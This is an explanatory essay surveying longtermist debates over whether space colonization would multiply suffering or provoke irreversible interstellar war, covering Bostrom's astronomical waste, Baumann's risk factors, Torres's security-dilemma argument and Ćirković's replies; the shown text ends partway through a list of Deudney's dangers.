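# Space colonization as a risk factor for mass suffering and irreversible conflict

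## Why longtermists want humanity to settle other stars

Space colonization means founding self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth, at first perhaps on Mars and eventually around other stars. People who care a great deal about the far future disagree over whether humanity should attempt it. Some expect settlement to create an enormous number of good lives and protect humanity from extinction. Others expect it to multiply whatever suffering and conflict the settlers bring with them, across distances too great for anyone to reverse the expansion later. Both groups think the stakes are huge because almost everyone who might ever live would live in a settled universe.

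Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to the far future when deciding what to do now. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. Some disasters would be both, such as an inescapable tyranny that kept whole planets in agony. Sudden and complete extinction would destroy humanity's potential without much suffering. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) gives a second such case, a society that has lost art, science and recreation and no longer knows what it is missing.

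There is some disagreement about what "scale" means here. Tobias Baumann, whose book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is about s-risks, counts the total amount of suffering, according to Rozas's *Review of the book*. Gottlieb objects that more beings will almost trivially mean more suffering, and would reserve the term "s-risk" for futures in which lives are on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. A galaxy of mostly contented people could therefore be a suffering catastrophe by Baumann's definition but not by Gottlieb's.

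The dispute is about large-scale space colonization, meaning the settlement of very many planets or galaxies. In *Thoughts on space colonisation*, Baumann (2020) excludes mining, exploration and even small colonies, none of which he regards as an s-risk. He also doubts that many people will want to live in space, since it is more like Antarctica than the Americas.

### How many lives are at stake

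Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. At ten billion people a century, 10¹⁷ people could live in that time. Even a 1% chance that humanity lasts that long gives an expected 10¹⁵ future people, a figure Gottlieb takes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Settled space would hold far more people than Earth alone.

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost for every century humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He takes the supercluster to contain 10¹³ stars and supposes that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated minds at once, or roughly 10³⁸ lives per century. For readers who doubt that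 a simulation could be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10²³ people alive at a time, and a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives for each second of delay. Even on this cautious estimate, the supercluster would hold about a million times as many people in one century as Earth could in a billion years.

The larger figure, about 10⁴⁶, comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon*. He calculates that a civilization could process about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits with a tenth of the energy that the supercluster's stars radiate away in a century. He divides this by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being, and gets 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes.

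Both numbers are losses per century of delay, and the total number of people who could ever live would be many times greater. Ćirković's number is higher than Bostrom's because he assumes that a civilization could get more than a hundred thousand times as much computing out of the supercluster, and that each life would need about three thousand times less of it. His figure for each life looks too low, because the information needed to describe a person need not equal the computation needed to run one for a lifetime. Bostrom knew an earlier version of the estimate and declined to use it as a lower bound because no known technology comes anywhere near exploiting energy so completely. Ćirković still preferred his own figure years later. As Bostrom says, it hardly matters for the argument who is right, because the numbers are huge either way.

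Bostrom's assumption that these lives would be worth living matters more. He considers it undemanding, since people commonly suppose that most present lives are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could presumably arrange at least minimally decent conditions. Anyone who rejects the assumption can accept all of his arithmetic and read the result as an estimate of how many victims there could be.

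### Why the numbers do not call for haste

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly, even if every second of delay means trillions fewer lives. Delay shortens a very long future slightly, whereas extinction removes all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

To reconstruct the calculation, let *T* be the number of years the supercluster stays usable and *p* the probability that humanity ever gets there, and suppose that every year of use is worth the same. The expected value of the future is then proportional to *pT*. A delay of *d* years that raises the probability by one percentage point increases the expected value if (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) is greater than *pT*, or equivalently if *d* is less than 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01). Since a probability cannot exceed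 1, that limit is always at least a hundredth of *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay of less than ten million years would be worthwhile if it raised the probability by one percentage point.

This reasoning holds on any view that adds up welfare across people and does not discount future welfare, not just on strict utilitarianism, and Bostrom thinks both conditions can be relaxed a little. It changes for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. To them, extinction is terrible mainly because it cuts short existing lives, and speed regains some importance because fast progress might let people alive now survive long enough to benefit.

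According to the topic entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers tend to use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly, whereas he meant the loss from expanding late. This shift is understandable given his own conclusion. It also leaves the longtermist case for settlement compatible with considerable delay, which people who want to postpone expansion can use to support their position.

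Ćirković is less willing to wait than Bostrom. He argues that a civilization that has not spread is more exposed to existential risks of every sort, so delaying settlement is also dangerous. If he is right, settling other stars makes humanity safer, and Bostrom's priority on safety becomes a reason to do it.

### Settlement as insurance

Gottlieb presents this idea as a four-step argument. He calls two "pockets" of humanity *catastrophe independent* if a disaster in one does not necessarily cause a disaster in the other.

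- B1. An event can cause extinction or the collapse of civilization only if it strikes every pocket of humanity.
- B2. Making the pockets independent of each other vastly lowers the chance that one event strikes them all.
- B3. Space colonization would make them independent.
- B4. Therefore space colonization would vastly lower the chance that one event strikes them all.

Settling other stars could lower the risk of human extinction because a disaster that destroys one settlement may spare the others. If three settlements each have an independent one-in-ten chance of being destroyed in a given century, the chance that all three perish in that century is one in a thousand. But if there is also a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster that would destroy every settlement, the risk of extinction is at least one in twenty, however many settlements humanity founds.

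So the argument depends mainly on B3, which Gottlieb concedes is true of some dangers but not others. An asteroid that ruined Earth would not harm Mars. A physics experiment that produced a black hole on Earth might also destroy the Moon, but probably not a colony around another star. His main exception is misaligned artificial intelligence, a highly capable system whose goals conflict with human ones. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's view that such a system, if it struck Earth, would probably reach every other settlement too. Gottlieb replies that nobody ever thought settlement could remove all existential risk, and that it does remove the part that settlements do not share.

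Settling other stars would most clearly protect humanity from natural dangers, which are rare. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, cites a traditional figure of about one in a hundred million per year for an asteroid impact that ends the species. Ord's estimate for all existential catastrophes together, which Gottlieb quotes, is one in six over the next hundred years. Asteroids can account for almost none of that risk, and much of it must come from human activity. Settlement would therefore help a great deal if engineered pandemics and nuclear wars stayed on one planet, but rather little in the near term if the worst human-made dangers reached the settlements too. Over millions of years the natural dangers add up, and it becomes hard to dispute Ćirković's remark that a single biosphere is more fragile than many.

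Settling space is also expensive, and refuges and food stockpiles on Earth protect against some of the same disasters, so it might be a poor use of a fixed budget for reducing existential risk. Gottlieb replies that launch costs are falling steeply. NASA's space shuttle cost $54,500 per kilogram put into orbit, and SpaceX's target for its Starship rocket is $10. He adds that much of the money would come from people drawn to space for its own sake, who would not otherwise have spent it on safety. He also concedes that the four steps don't require anyone to begin now.

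The argument seems sound, but it gives no reason to fill a galaxy. A handful of self-sufficient settlements, some of them preferably very far away, would provide most of the protection. To justify expanding further, longtermists need the argument from numbers and some reason to think that the additional lives would be good.

### Will our descendants be kind?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), make the most careful case that humanity's survival can be expected to do more good than harm. They first project today's world outwards, with its people, farm animals and wildlife, and get no clear answer. Total welfare in their model is positive if each creature's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number, because small wild animals then count for more and many of their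 lives may be bad.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about motives. Future agents will have powerful tools, so a great deal depends on what they want for others. Their values might be parallel to those we would hold after long and well-informed reflection, orthogonal (they care about things that leave us indifferent), or anti-parallel (they prize what we abhor). Brauner and Grosse-Holz think anti-parallel values are very unlikely, because descendants who reflect will have more knowledge and time than we do, and values that merely drift can drift in countless directions, only a few of which are the reverse of ours. They therefore expect deliberate effort to go far more often into making things good than into making them bad.

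Settlement could also cause suffering without malice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of factory farming, in which animals suffer as a side effect of meat production. A future civilization might similarly use vast numbers of sentient digital minds as tools without considering how they feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a small amount of active benevolence could outweigh a large amount of indifference, because minds designed to be happy would produce more happiness than minds designed for work would produce suffering with the same resources. They conclude that settlement has positive expected value on a majority of views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not an overwhelming majority, and negative expected value on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

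They put little hope in wiser descendants deciding to stop. Descendants who would stop for moral reasons would probably have settled space decently anyway, and malicious or indifferent ones would continue. In their model, where the value of the future ranges from about −0.9 to 0.9, the option to stop adds only 0.07.

Anthony DiGiovanni answered them on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many longtermists publish. Part of his reply is ethical. Adding up happiness and subtracting suffering leads to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world of flourishing people with no suffering is worse than one in which a larger population lives in torment, provided that the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni finds this unacceptable. It moves him towards suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to preventing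 suffering over creating happiness, and in particular towards versions on which no amount of happiness makes up for the most extreme suffering. If he is right, descendants who shared most people's considered values could still build a future that was bad overall. But his position can favour a mediocre world over a near-utopia with a minute chance of one unbearable experience. DiGiovanni acknowledges this awkward result and replies that rival theories also give bad results when probabilities are tiny.

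His other objections concern what will happen. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would keep human-caused suffering from growing would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Digital minds are stranger to us than pigs and may be easier to ignore. The values that last will also tend to favour more life, since cultures without such values leave fewer successors. These values can increase suffering even when everyone means well.

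Perhaps his best point is that it is hard to make something good. Many longtermists believe that a valuable life needs several things together, such as real relationships and achievement as well as pleasure. Pain, however, is bad by itself. On that view, a civilization that gets things half right may produce much that is bad and little that is good. This challenges the comparison of intended benefits with side effects, the step Brauner and Grosse-Holz are least sure of, and it can persuade people who don't hold a suffering-focused view. It is much less persuasive to hedonists, who can count simple pleasure as fully good.

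The two sides also differ over who would settle space if humanity died out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that aliens or some later species might do so, with worse results, which would give even pessimists a reason to want humans to survive. DiGiovanni argues that if the chance of such a replacement is one in four, its expansion would have to be more than four times as bad as ours before a pessimist should prefer ours. He thinks the evidence is too weak to support that. He argues against trying to hasten extinction, but thinks longtermists would do better to work on how the future goes if humanity survives.

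### How the dispute developed

The worry that space settlement would increase suffering is older than most of the academic writing about it. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay begun in 2011, Tomasik estimated a roughly 70% chance that settlement would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness. He still advised people who shared his concern to bargain with supporters of settlement rather than fight them.

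Phil Torres made the argument in the journal *Futures* in 2018, predicting that distant settlements would live in permanent fear of one another. Ćirković replied there the next year. Also in 2019, Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, published "Risk factors for s-risks", which includes large-scale settlement among the conditions that make the worst outcomes more likely. Baumann later used the same title for a chapter of *Avoiding the Worst*. The political scientist Daniel Deudney brought the military and political objections together in *Dark Skies* (2020), and Marko Kovic's "Risks of space colonization" followed in *Futures* in 2021. Gottlieb considered these critics' arguments in 2023 and favored settlement, but said he was not especially confident in the assumptions behind his answer.

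## How expansion could multiply suffering

The main argument that settlement could multiply suffering comes from Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*. He treats large-scale space colonization as a risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe without being one itself. High blood pressure, for example, makes strokes more common, though many people who have it never suffer one. Baumann himself draws a comparison with disaster planning, where poor government can make the damage worse even if it did not cause the disaster. He prefers to look for such conditions because detailed stories about how the far future might go wrong are very speculative.

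His essay lists four factors: advanced technology, too little effort to prevent s-risks, weak security and law enforcement, and values too different for factions to compromise. Space colonization comes under advanced technology because it would increase civilization's capacity to cause suffering. One planet can contain only so much suffering. If humans settled one in a million of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, there would be about 100,000 inhabited systems. A wrong that affected all of Earth would cause 100,000 times as much suffering if every system repeated it at the same scale, and 100 times as much if only one system in a thousand did.

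These scenarios are risks, not predictions. Baumann says that space colonization raises the stakes, but that he does not consider it bad in itself and that it could also do a great deal of good. According to Rozas, Baumann estimates in his later book that the probability of an s-risk occurring is at least one in a thousand, and argues that this is enough to make prevention a priority. Rozas is uneasy about this reasoning because multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes can make almost any conceivable horror the most urgent problem there is.

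Capacity causes harm only when it is put to bad use. The book distinguishes suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, suffering that is a side effect of something people want, and suffering that arises in nature. A sadistic dictator could inflict the first kind, and could do far more damage with many planets than with one, especially if strong defences kept everyone else out. Hostility between factions also makes things worse, because people who despise each other's values will not agree even to measures that require little sacrifice and would prevent a lot of suffering. Indifference may be the most ordinary danger. Powerful people could know about the suffering and be able to prevent it, but not care enough to do so.

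Baumann guesses that a world with all four risk factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one. He reasons that a society can often make up for one weakness if the rest of it works well. Where few people care about suffering, a government that tries to accommodate everyone may still adopt inexpensive reforms, such as better ways of stunning animals before slaughter. Where values have diverged, a basic rule against deliberate cruelty may prevent the worst outcomes if someone enforces it.

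In a simple model, a cruel practice spreads only if public concern, political compromise and law enforcement all fail to stop it, and each fails independently with a probability of one in ten. The practice then spreads with a probability of one in a thousand. With one safeguard already gone, the probability is one in a hundred. With two gone it is one in ten, and with all three gone the practice is certain to spread. Expansion multiplies the damage by the number of places the practice can reach. Real safeguards would probably not be independent, since people who don't care about suffering are unlikely to pass laws against it. The risk would then start higher than one in a thousand and rise less steeply as safeguards were lost.

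### The possible victims

Factory farming is the usual example of how a larger catastrophe could arise. In its introduction to s-risks, the Center for Reducing Suffering attributes such catastrophes to technological capacity combined with moral indifference, and warns that something similar could happen on an astronomical scale. Tomasik points out that many brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway, so greater intelligence may not prevent it.

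Farmed animals could be among the victims, because a larger population would eat more meat. Gottlieb expects settlement to reduce this suffering. Raising cows in a space colony would be impractical, and people want the taste of meat without the suffering, so settlers would have a strong reason to perfect meat grown from cells. This is plausible for sealed habitats, which have little room for livestock. It is less convincing for planets with open land and breathable air, which could hold far more people.

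Wild animals might outnumber every other group. Tomasik worries that settlers would terraform planets, making them habitable for Earth's species, and would spread animals whose lives are full of suffering. Others might practise directed panspermia, deliberately sending microbes to start life on other worlds. Microbes presumably feel nothing, but over a very long time they could evolve into animals that can feel. Baumann thinks that spreading life this way may be much cheaper than settling people, so it might happen even if people never settle space.

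In *Space ectogenesis*, Edwards (2021) recommends sending spacecraft with frozen seeds and embryos of humans and other species to planets around other stars, where robots would raise them and build up ecosystems. This is close to what Tomasik fears. The robots would raise humans only after other animals had turned out to be free of illness. Edwards hopes for a growing chain of living worlds across the galaxy, but he does not discuss whether the animals on them would have good lives.

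Baumann's book also considers artificial minds. Rozas reports that if computers could run minds that feel, experimenting on vast numbers of them might be the cheapest way to get accurate results in some sciences. Such minds would need no air or food, so they could exist where no animal could live. *The Case Against The Stars*, a book written during a research internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, also covers human colonists, who might live under entrenched totalitarian regimes or die in wars.

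### Antarctica or America

In 2019 Baumann thought civilization would probably spread through the universe once settlement became technically and economically viable. He was more doubtful in *Thoughts on space colonisation* (2020), because people may not want to live somewhere even if they can.

Baumann compares two earlier frontiers, the Americas and Antarctica. Crossing the Atlantic was expensive, but many could afford it, the land was about as hospitable as Europe, and emigrants hoped to make their fortunes there. Even so, interest in the Americas rose and fell, and some colonies failed. Antarctica costs about as much to reach and people can live there, yet two centuries after its discovery it has only a few research stations. Other planets would be worse, since Antarctica at least has Earth's air and gravity. Humanity is also not short of land. Baumann says there is unused land within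 30 miles of central London in any direction. People lack space close to jobs and transport, which they pay high rents for and which a new colony could not offer.

This reluctance might not last. Baumann mentions that people could come to believe they should create as many beings as possible, especially happy ones, or that competition could reward whoever left the most descendants until land ran short.

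Judging by the comparison with Antarctica, most people would probably stay at home, but a few emigrants might be enough to fill a galaxy. If every settled system founded another settlement every 10,000 years, one settlement would become more than 100,000 in 170,000 years. Baumann's doubts apply to every new voyage, since each would need volunteers. Still, people whose ancestors had crossed between stars might be less averse to the idea than Londoners are.

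He also argues that matter and energy from space could be used to create suffering beings without any human settlers, and he finds this more plausible if nobody has another use for the resources. He concludes that the risk depends on the technological capacity to create a large amount of suffering, not on the number of colonies or the size of the human population. Keeping people on Earth would therefore not be enough to prevent an s-risk, because a civilization could stay at home and still send out machines or microbes.

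### Kovic's three classes of risk

*Risks of space colonization* (Kovic, 2021) covers a wider range of harms. Kovic calls space colonization humanity's best bet for long-term survival and considers its expected value immense, but he also thinks some of its risks could do orders of magnitude more harm than all the good humanity's future might contain. He groups the risks under prioritization, aberration and conflict.

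Prioritization risks come from settling space when other problems are more pressing. Governments might neglect current existential risks in order to pay for colonies, or speed up technology so much that new dangers arise before anyone is ready for them. Edwards replies that waiting carries a prioritization risk too, because a civilization that delays its survival missions might later lose the ability to launch them.

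Aberration risks are unprecedented harms that settlers would cause inadvertently. Settlers might have worse lives than people have today, at least for a time. They might wipe out alien microbes and any life that could have evolved from them. They might cause suffering on an astronomical scale by spreading wild animals or running simulations that can suffer. Kovic also includes failures to act, as when people know about a moral problem and could solve it but do nothing.

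He lists four conflict risks:

- Self-sufficient colonies might declare independence from Earth, and the resulting war could kill more people than any before it.
- Extremist groups might found reactionary colonies that reject Earth's moral standards and make life needlessly miserable.
- Colonies that had grown apart in culture, politics and values might come to see one another as threats and fight.
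- Humans might meet a hostile extraterrestrial intelligence, which Kovic considers extremely dangerous but rare.

Large-scale colonization would multiply aberration and conflict risks, because both can grow with the number of settlements. Prioritization risks, however, arise before many people have left Earth, and one very expensive colony on Mars could cause them.

Kovic judges space colonization by weak negative utilitarianism, the view that happiness and suffering both count, but suffering counts more. He concludes that colonizing space is worthwhile only if people work to reduce its risks, and that they have an obligation to make it as safe as possible, which he thinks means starting on governance now. This conclusion doesn't follow from his moral view alone, which leaves open whether suffering counts twice as much as happiness or a thousand times as much.

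### How much happiness outweighs suffering

Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (2018) offers a more exact approach, which Gottlieb applies to space. A person's exchange rate is their moral judgement of how many units of happiness are needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. Their expected ratio is their forecast of how many units of happiness the future will hold for each unit of suffering.

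Althaus proposes a thought experiment to find someone's exchange rate. You could create a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a kind, intelligent utopia. How many people would have to live in the utopia before you would create this world? Someone who answers 1,000 has an exchange rate of 10, meaning they think ten utopian lives make up for one life of extreme suffering. Someone who answers a million has an exchange rate of 10,000.

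Suppose the future holds *S* units of suffering, and we expect *E* units of happiness for each one. If it takes *R* units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering, the expected value of the future is *S*(*E* − *R*). For example, suppose that everyone expects ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and that each settled system contains one unit of suffering.

| Exchange rate | Value of one system | Value of 100,000 systems |
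|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9 | +900,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −90 | −9,000,000 |

Expanding into space would magnify the outcome, whether good or bad. Two people could agree about everything that will happen in a settled galaxy and still disagree about whether it is the best or the worst thing humanity ever did. The larger the settlement, the more their disagreement would matter.

Gottlieb finds weak negative utilitarianism the most plausible of the negative views, and he doubts that it would change the answer about space unless the expected ratio of happiness to suffering were very low. That seems right for someone with an exchange rate of 2 or 3. But the view allows any finite rate above 1, and at a rate of 100 even a future with fifty times as much happiness as suffering would be bad. The same arithmetic gives Kovic a reason to put safety first. For someone with an exchange rate of 20, measures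 that raised the expected ratio from 10 to 30 would raise the value per system from −10 to +10.

The table may wrongly assume that expansion doesn't change the expected ratio. Gottlieb suggests that wealth from space, in addition to cheaper cultured meat, could raise future welfare. He cites an estimate that the asteroid Davida is worth over $100 trillion, more than the world's output in 2020. Baumann gives such riches less weight because mining and energy make up only a small part of the economy. Wealth also helps only those whose interests someone takes into account, and richer settlers could afford more meat.

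Some people think no amount of happiness can outweigh the most extreme suffering, so they have no finite exchange rate between the two. For them, a good future would have to contain no such suffering, which would be difficult for a large civilization to achieve. If each of 100,000 systems had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of producing it, the chance that all of them would avoid it would be about one in 22,000.

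### Whether more suffering makes a future worse

By Gottlieb's standard, the extra suffering of a larger population is a catastrophe only if lives are on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. Rozas agrees with Baumann about most things but objects to his counting total suffering. If a universe contained enough wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of very mild discomfort, the discomfort would add up to an s-risk by Baumann's definition, which is hard to believe.

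In a more difficult case, a scenario of Kovic's that Gottlieb discusses, ten billion people live on Earth about as well as people do now. Two billion live on Venus with chronic breathing problems because an attempt to terraform the planet failed, and half a million live on Mars with bone and muscle disease and radiation damage to their DNA. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person on Earth has a welfare of 10, each person on Venus 2 and each person on Mars 1. Settlement has then raised total welfare from 100 billion to just over 104 billion, but lowered the average from 10 to about 8.7.

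Gottlieb says that most reasonable theories would prefer the settled solar system as long as the lives on Venus and Mars are worth living. Anyone who judges by average welfare would disagree. Whether a life is worth living also depends on the exchange rate, meaning how many units of happiness it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. A Venusian who has three units of happiness for every unit of suffering has a life worth living at an exchange rate of 2, but not at 5.

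One can accept Rozas's example and still reject Gottlieb's standard on suffering-focused grounds. Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, argues that when people and animals suffer extremely, we should put their interest in avoiding that suffering above everything else. Nobody suffers extremely in the universe of mild discomfort, so he need not call it a catastrophe. Suppose instead that one person in a thousand is in agony on Earth, and that the proportion is the same in each of 100,000 settled systems of similar size. Lives are no worse on the whole than they would have been without settlement, so Gottlieb would not call this a suffering catastrophe either. Yet 100,000 times as many people are in agony, and the increase in happy people does not help them.

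This reply seems strong against Gottlieb's definition, but it is weaker as an argument against settlement. Someone who gives enough weight to the happy lives can admit that the additional agony is terrible and still think the overall outcome is worthwhile.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson would give the happy lives no weight. He holds that adding beings never makes things better in itself, that nothing can counterbalance suffering, and that the best possible population is zero. On this view, every inhabited system that contains any suffering makes the universe worse. Even so, human settlement need not be worse than the alternative, because another civilization might use the same resources. The Center for Reducing Suffering considers this uncertainty a reason not to conclude that human extinction would be better than expansion, even on views where only reducing bad things matters.

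## Whether distant settlements would fight, and whether anyone could stop them

Kovic expects colonies that have grown apart to see one another as threats, and Phil Torres argued that settlers would probably fight even with a whole galaxy to live in. Torres made this argument at length in *Futures* and more briefly in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. If Torres is right, settling space could make human extinction more likely.

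### Torres's argument

Torres first claims that settlers would become increasingly different from one another. Living things on different planets would adapt to different conditions, as species do on separate islands, and technology would let people change their bodies and brains much faster than natural selection could. Their descendants might have different lifespans, emotions and ways of thinking, as well as different languages, religions and governments. Some might even doubt that the others were conscious, and people who believe that a creature cannot feel pain may see nothing wrong with harming it.

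Neighbours who cannot understand each other's motives have trouble trusting each other. If one builds defences, the other may take them for preparations to attack and arm itself, which seems to confirm the first one's fears. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people who cannot trust one another need a common power, which he called the Leviathan, to keep them in order. Within a country, the state is that power. Torres thinks space is too large for such a power to work. The star Gliese 581, for example, is about 20 light-years away, which is close by galactic standards. If settlers there called for help, the call would take 20 years to reach Earth, and police travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 years to arrive.

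That leaves deterrence, in which each side stays peaceful because it expects devastating retaliation if it attacks. Torres doubts this would work either. With perhaps billions of species in space, a victim might not know whom to punish. Redirected asteroids or giant lasers might also destroy a civilization before it could strike back, since defences have often lagged behind new weapons. A peaceful settlement that feared a future attack would then have a reason to strike first.

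The case for striking first depends on how well attacks work. Suppose that your neighbour will attack with probability *q* if you leave it alone, that any attack destroys its target with probability *a*, and that a neighbour that survives your attack always retaliates. If you wait, your chance of being destroyed is *qa*. If you strike first, it is (1 − *a*)*a*, because the neighbour must survive your attack and then succeed in its own. Striking first is therefore safer only if *a* is greater than 1 − *q*. If the neighbour has a one-in-ten chance of attacking, attacks must succeed more than nine times in ten. But the neighbour can do the same calculation. If each side knows that the other is tempted to strike, *q* rises for both, and striking first starts to look safer even with less reliable weapons.

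Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) goes through Torres's longer version of the argument. Torres considers two ways countries keep the peace without a world government: democracies tend not to fight each other, and neither do countries that profit from trading with each other. Torres replies that nothing guarantees settlements will be democratic or will trade.

Danaher objects that the argument shows at most that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He also expects isolation to make war less likely. Hobbes thought people fought for scarce resources, safety and reputation. Settlements 200 light-years apart would share no resources and would rarely hear from each other, so Danaher sees little reason for either to care what the other was doing. This seems right about resources and reputation but less convincing about safety, because a settlement that rarely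 hears from a heavily armed neighbour may worry more. Torres also imagines settlers who want to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer, and they would care about neighbours at any distance.

### How far a government could reach

In a 2019 essay that Gottlieb quotes, Kevin Kohler looked at the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and suggested that a government can govern about as far as a message can travel in three months and an army in six. At that distance, a ruler would hear of a rebellion after three months and have soldiers there after nine.

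| | Kohler's limit | Mars | Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way message | 3 months | 4 to 24 minutes | about 50 months |
| Moving an army | 6 months | about 4 months | about 17 years at a quarter of light speed |

Mars is close enough to Earth for practical communication, with messages taking between 4 and 24 minutes according to The Space Review. Distance would restrict armies more. The American probe Mariner 7 reached Mars in 128 days in 1969, but the planets line up for an efficient journey only about every 26 months. Rebels who acted just after a fleet left Earth might have two years to prepare for the next one.

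Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, so a message there would take about 17 times as long as Kohler's limit allows. Gottlieb adds that even a hypothetical Alcubierre drive, which would contract the space ahead of a ship and expand the space behind it, would be too slow. The journey would still take about 32 months at one and a half times the speed of light.

Gottlieb concludes that the governable region extends about six light-months from its centre, but the figures he quotes imply a smaller one. Radio messages travel at the speed of light, so they cover only three light-months in three months. An army moving at a quarter of that speed would cover one and a half light-months in six months. The difference hardly matters, since either region contains all the Sun's planets and no other star.

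Four empires are a small sample, and Kohler's limit may apply only to governments that rule their provinces directly. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) also expects physical limits to constrain sovereignty in space, and argues that lasting settlement will require new models of governance. Ćirković is less concerned, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. This comparison is hard to reconcile with Kohler's figures for real empires, which are measured in months. Longer lives might keep a ruler interested in a distant province, but they would not make help arrive sooner.

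### Why war between stars may be difficult

If distance kept Earth from getting an army to Proxima in time to put down a rebellion, it would also make it hard for Proxima to conquer Earth. Ćirković argues that the defenders of a planetary system would have overwhelming advantages in information, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. Suppose Earth sent a fleet to attack Gliese 581 at a quarter of the speed of light. The fleet's latest information about the target would be 20 years old when it left, and the defenders could spend another 80 years improving their weapons before it arrived.

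Attackers would also have little to gain. Defenders about to lose could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Even if 99% of the galaxy's stars were settled, about a billion would remain undefended. Fanatics might still fight to spread a creed, but Ćirković points out that broadcasting it would take far fewer resources. He makes an exception for wars in which one side has far better technology, though he considers such wars highly unlikely between human factions. He may be too confident, because settlements could keep their discoveries secret and become very unequal over thousands of years.

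Ćirković also doubts that our descendants would want to fight. He traces war to evolved drives such as aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin. Minds that lived on computers and could copy themselves easily would have no genes to pass on and little to compete for, so he expects them to leave these drives behind. He says that anyone who thinks war has other main causes has to show it.

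This does not answer the security dilemma, which requires only fear and a wish to survive. Ćirković also relies on a kind of selection elsewhere in the same article, where he argues that agents determined to build spaceships would defeat agents determined to make paperclips and fill the universe with their own values. If civilizations still compete this way, those that arm themselves and expand may be the ones that last.

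He is more convincing about the weapons that could "destroy entire galaxies" in the *Futures* paper. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and about ten times more if dark matter is included. It would also take at least ten million years, giving the other side plenty of time to respond.

However, an attacker could kill the people living around the galaxy's stars without scattering the stars themselves. Blowing Earth apart would take roughly 10³² joules. Blowing apart 100,000 Earths would take about 60 trillion times less energy than unbinding the galaxy, and killing everyone on them would take even less. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries more about dangers that might spread by themselves, such as self-replicating machines or vacuum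 decay, a collapse of empty space into a more stable state. Ćirković regards vacuum decay as pure speculation.

Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Lasers powered by a whole galaxy of stars could destroy a planet like Earth within milliseconds and without warning. But attackers in the Andromeda galaxy would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but would almost always miss habitats that changed course at random.

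Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light could steer towards such habitats. But defenders could see them coming and would only have to nudge them off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion fleets would be the least effective, because they would have to brake for thousands of years where defenders could see them. Wiblin concludes that well-prepared defenders would have a strong advantage, and that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

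This advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars. If attackers in Andromeda launched a projectile at 90% of the speed of light, defenders here could have about a quarter of a million years between seeing the launch and being hit. If it came from Proxima, they would have less than six months. People living on planets could not dodge, and Wiblin himself says that a civilization is extremely vulnerable while it is clustered around a few predictable objects. The first interstellar settlements would probably be clustered like this and fairly close to Earth, so the most dangerous period could come early.

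### Deudney's six dangers

Distance offers even less protection inside the solar system, which is where Deudney's *Dark Skies* locates most of the trouble. Gottlieb summarizes the six dangers that Deudney expects from expansion:

- Settlers would have new opportunities for increasingly violent war.
- Natural threats would grow, because people who can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also aim them at it.
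- People would abandon restraints on dangerous technologies.
- Totalitarian rule would become more likely.
- Humanity would split into species and cultures that were alien to one another.
- New technologies would bring dangers that nobody has foreseen.

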